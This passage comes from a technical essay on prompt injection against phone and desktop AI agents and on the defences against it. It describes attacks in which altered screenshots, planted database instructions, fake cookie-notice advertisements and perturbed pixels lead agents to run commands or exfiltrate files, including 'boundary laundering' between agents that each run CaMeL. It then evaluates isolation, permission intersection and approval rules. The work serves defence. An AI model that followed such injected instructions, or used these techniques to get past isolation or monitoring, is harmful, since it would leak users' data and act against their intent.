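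The catalogue ends six months before Zhang and colleagues reported their attack on AppAgent, so it could not have included that attack. Of the seven stages, the altered screenshot gave the attacker initial access, and the command on the PC was the action on the objective. The model did not have to break any rule to type a message. Whether the attack also involved lateral movement depends on where it began. It moved from the phone to the PC, but the agent's program, which supplied the model's input, was already running on the PC.

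By this count, the AppAgent attack has only two or three stages, while 22 attacks in the catalogue's table have at least four (the abstract gives the number as at least 21). Yet the AppAgent attack ended in a command on the user's computer, which Brodt and colleagues consider the most severe kind of outcome. The number of stages is therefore a poor measure of how dangerous an attack is.

The attack on Claude's preferences has more stages, including persistence, lateral movement, and command and control. Only two of the 36 catalogued attacks achieved command and control through prompts.

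Brodt and colleagues also reviewed defences and found only three kinds that address lateral movement. Two work within a device, by restricting an agent's tools or isolating sensitive data from the model. The third detects output that copies the instructions in the input, as a worm's output would. It might miss an attack that passes from a phone to a computer only once, because the text that reaches the computer need not resemble the text that misled the phone agent.

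## What isolation is supposed to prevent, and how far it does

Isolation can stop a hop by removing one of its three conditions. It can keep the attacker's text away from the program that would relay it, prevent that program from passing the text on in a form that still has an effect, or deny the receiver the authority to act on it. An agent that answers messages has to read them, so developers can rarely keep all hostile text out. Most barriers therefore limit the form in which the text can be passed on, or what the receiver can do. Researchers have tested some of these barriers on desktop agents, but apparently none on an attack that crosses from a phone to a computer.

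### A separate display on the phone

Android Authority's *Android’s new Computer Control feature shows the Rabbit R1 was ahead of its time* (2025) describes a framework Google was then building into Android. Computer Control creates a virtual display, separate from the one the user sees, opens the app the agent will operate there, and sends taps and key presses to that display. The user can watch a mirrored copy. An app can use the framework only if the operating system lists its signing certificate as trusted and the user agrees, either for one session or for all future ones. The framework can also stop a session from opening any app except the one it is automating.

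In February 2026, Google announced that Gemini could use apps in the background and that the user could watch a live view or take over (Google, 2026). According to *Android intelligent OS core modules* (utzcoz, 2026), this feature uses Computer Control.

The design should keep out some of the text that misled agents in earlier experiments. A faint overlay or a notification banner on the user's display would not normally appear on the virtual display. The agent also receives its images directly from the virtual display, so there is no screenshot file in shared storage for another app to alter. In an attack by Du and colleagues, a WhatsApp message led the agent to look for a verification code among the phone's text messages. Confining the session to one app would have stopped this attack.

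Isolation would not have kept that message from the agent, because the message was in the app that the user had asked the agent to open. The same is true of anything in the conversation with Alice.

Independent developers' agents also can't get the permission this protection requires, so the five frameworks in the July study would have to go on using ADB. A task that involves several apps needs a less restricted session, in which an agent misled by planted text could do more. Google's *Android's Agentic Future* mentions further safeguards against prompt injection in Android, but nobody appears to have published a test of attacks on Computer Control.

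### A container around the phone agent's program

A user can run the agent's program on the controlling PC inside a virtual machine or under a separate account with few permissions. The attack on AppAgent would still run its command, but inside the virtual machine or with that account's permissions, and the attacker would not find the user's documents or logged-in browser there.

How much isolation helps depends on what the user puts inside the isolated environment. The program needs a key for the model's service and the cryptographic key that the phone accepted for ADB, and an attacker who ran a command there could steal both. The program does not need saved passwords or a synchronised documents folder, so the user can keep those outside.

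The agent program also needs few network connections, usually just one to the model's service and, if the phone isn't connected by cable, one to the phone. Zhang and colleagues note that a real attacker could use the command to download a larger program or open a remote session. A firewall that allows only the necessary connections should block both. It could not stop an attacker from copying data to the phone, where the malicious app may have its own internet access.

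A container does little to protect the phone. The agent's program has to control the phone through ADB, so a command run inside the container could do the same. An attack could start in a sandboxed app, pass through an isolated PC and return to the phone, where it could install apps and copy files. This follows from how ADB works, though nobody appears to have tried it.

The main drawback of isolation is inconvenience, because the user has to connect the phone to the virtual machine and copy in any file the agent needs. No published experiment repeats the AppAgent attack against a contained program, so the benefit is inferred from the fact that the command had only the permissions of the account that ran it.

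### What Windows offers

Microsoft's *Experimental Agentic Features* (2025) describes an agent workspace, a separate Windows session in which an agent works under its own account. The feature is in preview and off by default. Microsoft's *Securing AI agents on Windows* (2025) says the workspace relies on recognised security boundaries that the company will defend, which implies that Microsoft would treat a way to bypass them as a flaw to fix.

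If the user allows it, an agent in the workspace can still read and change files in the Documents, Downloads, Desktop, Music, Pictures and Videos folders. Later preview versions let the user decide on this access separately for each agent. Many people keep almost all the files they value in those six folders, so an attacker who misleads an agent with this access may have no reason to escape the workspace.

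These versions also run MCP servers in the workspace by default if a developer has registered them with Windows. A user would typically install a server like adb-mcp without registering it, so it would presumably run outside the workspace.

Microsoft's *Windows platform security for AI agents* (June 2026) introduced Microsoft Execution Containers (MXC), which let developers set limits on an agent that Windows then enforces. The lightest form restricts which files and network addresses a process can use. A stronger form gives the agent its own session, account, clipboard and input devices. Its first release supports only non-interactive sessions, which would not suit a desktop agent that clicks through apps. Microsoft also plans small virtual machines for riskier work, citing research in which models have become better at escaping sandboxes. OpenClaw can already run its gateway and node with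 MXC on Windows.

What a developer runs inside a container matters as much as the container's strength. In an example on Microsoft's page *Build and run agents locally on Windows*, a coding agent runs in the user's session, while its tool calls and generated code can run in containers. A similar arrangement might not have contained the flaw in AppAgent, because the agent's own program built the command and passed it to the shell. The developer would have to run the whole program inside the container.

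MXC was also far from finished at its release. Origin, which examined the source code, quotes Microsoft's warning that "no MXC profiles should be treated as security boundaries currently". According to unofficial notes by dsebastien, by October 2026 the documentation described stricter limits on files and network traffic. Even so, dsebastien recommends MXC only as a guard against accidents.

Microsoft offers companies the strongest separation by letting agents work on disposable cloud computers, so that a successful attack damages only that machine. A phone agent's program could run on one, but the phone would then have to accept ADB commands over a network, which has its own risks.

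### Authority that can only shrink

When a phone and a computer exchange requests, the computer has to decide what the phone's requests may do. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) notes that a valid credential may let an agent into a system without establishing which actions it is authorised to take. The system also has to check whom the agent is acting for.

If each device and agent has its own identity, the owner can revoke a lost phone's access without disconnecting everything else, and can see afterwards which device sent a task. Similarly, when agents on one computer run in MXC's separate sessions, Windows records their activity under a different identity from the user's.

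Each identity should have only the permissions it needs, so a phone that supplies photographs should not be able to start programs. If the phone requests more permissions, the request should require approval from someone with the authority to grant it, on a device that also has that authority. The check has to cover new functions as well as new roles, which OpenClaw's pairing rules once failed to do.

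A request should also never gain authority when one agent passes it to another. Suppose it passes through *n* devices or agents, and *P*₁ to *P*ₙ are the sets of actions that each may perform or request. The last one should then act only within

*E* = *P*₁ ∩ *P*₂ ∩ … ∩ *P*ₙ.

Each additional agent can either keep this set of permitted actions the same or shrink it. If the phone may request a file search and a photo upload, and the desktop agent can do both and also run commands, a task from the phone can use only the search and the upload. This holds even if the desktop agent passes the task to another agent that can delete databases.

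This limits the receiver's authority even if every model in the chain follows the attacker's instructions. It also limits the user, who might want to run a command on the PC from a train and may give the phone every permission in advance to make that possible. Permissions for a single task and a short time are a reasonable compromise. Microsoft recommends this in its principles for Windows agents, which also state that an agent should never have more rights than the user who started it. That second rule restricts an agent very little on a personal computer, where the owner can do almost everything, so the limit has to depend on the device as well as the person.

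These rules don't cover text that accompanies a legitimate request, such as a stranger's instruction among the messages that the user asks the desktop agent to read. The rule that David C cites would count the stranger as part of the chain, which would leave *E* empty and the agent unable to do anything. A useful system has to let the agent use the stranger's words as information without letting them determine its actions.

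### Planning before reading

Adaptive attacks, which an attacker revises in response to a defence, have defeated many published filters. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) notes that such defences offer no formal guarantees.

CaMeL (Capabilities for Machine Learning), which Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues introduced in 2025, does not try to recognise hostile text. It fixes the agent's plan before the agent reads any. Suppose the user asks an agent to find out which document Alice wants and email it to her. CaMeL would handle the request roughly as follows:

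1. A planning model receives the user's request and a description of the available tools, but not Alice's messages.
2. It writes a short program: get Alice's latest message, extract the document's name, find the file and email it to Alice.
3. An interpreter, which is ordinary software and not a model, runs the program and calls the tools.
4. When a step requires understanding Alice's message, the interpreter gives the message to a second model that has no tools. It stores this model's answer in a variable that the planning model never sees.
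5. The interpreter labels each value with its source and with who may read it, as *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains, and keeps track of which values it used to produce others.
6. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the labels against a security policy. For example, a policy could forbid emailing private data to someone who isn't allowed to read it.

If Alice's message contains an instruction to forward the user's whole inbox, the second model might follow it, but its answer can only fill the variable for the document's name. The program has no step for forwarding the inbox, and the message can't add one. CaMeL therefore prevents the text from reaching the next step as an instruction.

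The text can still do harm as information. If the message names a salary list instead of the lease that Alice wants, the program will look for the salary list and send it. The labels are meant to prevent this, but they only work if someone has specified who may read each file and written a policy that uses those permissions.

*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* reports that CaMeL stopped nearly all attacks in AgentDojo, a benchmark of email, banking, travel and messaging tasks, while completing a comparable number of tasks. CaMeL's main limitation is that it can't plan steps it hasn't read yet. It would have no safe way to do what UFO³ did, which was to complete every task listed in a spreadsheet, because the plan would have to come from untrusted data.

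### When one protected agent instructs another

A phone agent and a desktop agent could each use CaMeL and still be vulnerable when they work together. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler et al., 2026) demonstrated this with three agents that all ran CaMeL on GPT-5.2. The user asked an orchestrator to send a summary of job applicants to Julie on Slack. One agent read the applicants' details from a database, where the researchers had planted an instruction to email those details to an outside address.

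The database agent and the orchestrator both correctly treated this text as data that could not change their plans. The orchestrator then included the summary in its request to a third agent, which sends messages. That agent's planning model treated the whole request as coming from its user and added the email to its plan. The experiment involved no phone, but a phone agent's report could reach a desktop agent in the same way.

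The researchers call this boundary laundering. They also prove that in any hierarchy of two or more agents with a source of untrusted data, some request will let that data change an agent's plan. They assume that agents can use the result of one tool in a request to another, as most useful agents can.

Multi-CaMeL, the proposed solution, splits a request into an instruction, which the receiving agent's planning model reads, and a set of named values, which that model cannot see. The interpreter rejects an instruction if any part of it depends on a tool's output. The values keep their labels when they pass between agents.

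Peters-Gill and colleagues tested this by dividing AgentDojo's tools among several agents. The table shows the percentage of attacks that succeeded, out of 949 trials for each model and arrangement.

| Model | Without CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
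| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Average | 12.9% | 0.2% | 0.0% |

In individual agents, about nine attacks in 4,745 trials got past CaMeL, all of them cases of boundary laundering. That rate alone would hardly justify the extra protection, but the benchmark wasn't designed to exploit this weakness, and an attacker who knew about it could target it.

The figures for GPT-5.5 don't show that a good model makes CaMeL unnecessary either. The researchers warn that stronger, adaptive attacks might succeed where the benchmark's attacks failed, as happened with the Gemini phone agents that MobileProbe tested. Rewording an attack should not help against CaMeL's planning model, because that model never reads the attack.

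In a second benchmark of professional tasks, using CaMeL in each agent reduced the share of completed tasks by an average of 21.6 percentage points, or 13.4 points for GPT-5.5 and Fable 5. Multi-CaMeL reduced it by another 3.2 points on average, but by less than one point for those two models. Developers also have to document the format of every tool's output in advance, because the planning model must write code to handle results it can't see. None of these tests used security policies, so they measured how well CaMeL protects the plan but not how well the labels protect data.

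### A fixed plan for a changing screen

An agent that operates a screen normally looks at the result of each tap before choosing the next. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapts CaMeL to such agents by having the planning model write a program in advance, with a branch for every situation it can predict. The program can call a vision model to describe the screen, find a button or check whether a cookie notice is visible, and it uses the answer to choose the next branch.

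Such plans averaged 213 lines of code and 40 branches, compared with 52 lines and four branches for AgentDojo tasks. The system used 1.88 times as many tokens as an unprotected agent.

The researchers tested it on OSWorld, a benchmark of tasks in desktop applications such as Chrome and LibreOffice, so their results are only indirect evidence about phones. They report that the system retained up to 57% of a frontier model's performance. The figure is based on 109 tasks, apparently those that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had completed without protection. With protection, the agent completed 62 of them within five attempts, but only 31 (28%) on the first. Retrying is of limited use when the agent's mistakes can't be undone, such as sending Alice the wrong message.

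They also report that small models improved by up to 19%, but that figure compares three attempts with protection to what appears to be one attempt without it. On a first attempt, the protected UI-TARS agent completed 15% of the automatically scored tasks. Its unprotected score on the same tasks works out to about 18%.

CaMeL also protects less when an agent operates a computer through its screen. A policy can be written for a tool called "send email", but the coordinates of a click don't show whether it will send a message, delete a file or close an advertisement. Foerster and colleagues therefore used no policies and looked for attacks that were still possible without them.

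In one attack, called branch steering, an advertisement imitated a cookie notice. The plan included a step for dismissing cookie notices, so the agent clicked the advertisement and went to the attacker's website. Comparing the screenshot with the page's code stopped a simple version of this attack, but not one in which the attacker had also disguised the code. In another attack, small changes to an advertisement's pixels misled the vision model and got past a check by a second model. The researchers assumed that the attacker knew the task and could roughly predict the plan, which might be difficult for real attackers.

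If AppAgent had used such a plan, the altered screenshot could not have replaced a message the user had dictated. But if the user had asked for a reply based on Alice's last message, the attacker's words could still have ended up in the reply, and the PC's shell would have run them. An agent that uses CaMeL therefore still needs a safe command line.

*Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use* (2026) discusses a different approach, which is to mask parts of the screen that may contain an injection. This could work well for advertisements, but it is harder to apply to Alice's conversation, because the agent has to read the text that might be dangerous.

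### The Rule of Two across two devices

An owner who can't rebuild an agent can still avoid giving it the most dangerous combination of abilities. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) recommends that an agent have no more than two of three properties in one session. The properties are processing untrustworthy inputs, having access to sensitive systems or private data, and being able to change things or communicate externally. If a task needs all three and the agent can't start a new session with an empty context, a person has to approve its actions or the system needs another reliable check.

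Connecting two agents that each follow the rule can easily break it. Suppose a phone agent answers buyers' questions from a marketplace account that contains nothing private, and a desktop agent works with the user's files and sends emails. The user then has the phone agent report to the desktop agent.

| | A: untrustworthy inputs | B: private data or sensitive systems | C: changes or external communication |
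|---|---|---|---|
| Phone agent alone | Yes | No | Yes |
| Desktop agent alone | No | Yes | Yes |
| Both, once connected | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Even if the desktop agent starts a new session for each report, a buyer's instruction could enter that session inside the report. The phone and the desktop therefore have to count as one system.

The owner could comply with the rule again by removing any one of the three properties. The phone could send only an order number, which ordinary code on the PC would check against a list. The desktop agent could work in a container without the user's files, or it could draft emails without being able to send them. Each option makes the system less useful. In the Alice example, the phone agent has all three properties even without a PC, because it reads her messages, has access to private conversations and can send replies. Under Meta's rule, it should not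 operate without supervision.

Meta claims that the rule reduces the severity of attacks "deterministically". That is reasonable if ordinary code blocks the property the agent is supposed to lack, but Meta supports the claim with hypothetical examples, not tests. The rule also assumes that the developer knows what the agent can do. AppAgent's developers might have said that their agent had no access to files on the PC, because it needed none, but the unsafe command line gave it access.

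Meta presents the rule as an addition to ordinary security principles such as granting minimal permissions. An agent with only two of the properties can still do harm, for example by sending spam from the marketplace account.

### What should trigger a request for approval

Many of these barriers eventually depend on a person approving an action. Zhang and colleagues argue that this safeguard fails if the model selects which actions need approval, because hidden text can cause it to classify a sensitive action as routine.

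They recommend basing the decision on the action itself. For instance, ordinary code could require approval for every payment, deletion or message to a new contact, regardless of how the model interpreted the screen. They also recommend getting the approval through a separate channel, which matters most when a phone agent could tap the approval button on the phone it operates.

Rules of this kind are easiest to write on a desktop, where file deletions and shell commands have a recognisable form. Taps on a phone are difficult for the same reason that Foerster and colleagues found clicks difficult. Code could read a button's label from the accessibility tree, but a malicious app can supply a false label. Android's AppFunctions, which let apps offer named functions to agents, could help because a rule can identify a function more reliably than a tap. Google says that Gemini is designed to alert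 users before sensitive tasks such as purchases, but doesn't say whether fixed rules or the model's judgement trigger the alert.

The request for approval also has to come early enough. In the attack on AppAgent, the PC ran the command when the agent typed the message, so asking the user before sending the message would have been too late. The Hacker News notes that approval does not help against an app that reads what the agent types, because there is no suspicious action to approve.

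Even a well-timed approval request can fail if the user approves it without reading, as Meta acknowledges. Asking about every action would probably make this more common. Showing the exact file, recipient or command would help more than showing the model's summary, which the attacker may have influenced. None of the phone-agent studies measured how often users would approve an attacker's action, so it is uncertain how much protection approval requests provide.

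### One message through all the barriers

No available product is known to combine all these barriers, so this example is inferred from how each is meant to work. Suppose an attacker has taken over Alice's WeChat account. On the phone, the user asks the system to find out which document Alice wants and send it to her from the PC. The attacker sends a message asking for the lease, then telling the agent to run a command and email the user's tax returns to a stranger.

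The phone agent works on a virtual display and can open only WeChat. This keeps out text from other apps, but the attacker's message is in WeChat, so the agent reads it.

The planning model has already written the plan from the user's request. A second model reads the message and may try to follow instructions in it, but its answer can only fill the document name field. The phone sends this answer to the PC as a separate value, so the desktop agent's planning model never reads it as an instruction.

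The phone's credential permits searching one shared folder and sending a file to an existing contact, but not running commands. The desktop agent's program passes the document's name to the search function as a separate argument, without using a shell. If the name contains the attacker's instructions, the search finds no file with that name and the task fails.

A more careful attacker might leave out the instructions and just ask for the tax returns. The system then carries out the plan as intended, but with the wrong document. If the tax returns are outside the shared folder, the desktop agent's account can't open them, so the attack fails. If the user has copied them into the folder, a label could still prevent the system from sending them to Alice, if someone had set one.

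Without a label, the only remaining safeguard is the request for approval. A fixed rule triggers this request when a file is about to leave the computer, and it appears on the PC, where the phone agent can't tap it. It shows the names of the file and the recipient. The user, who asked for a document to be sent to Alice, sees that one is about to be sent to her and may approve it without noticing which document it is.
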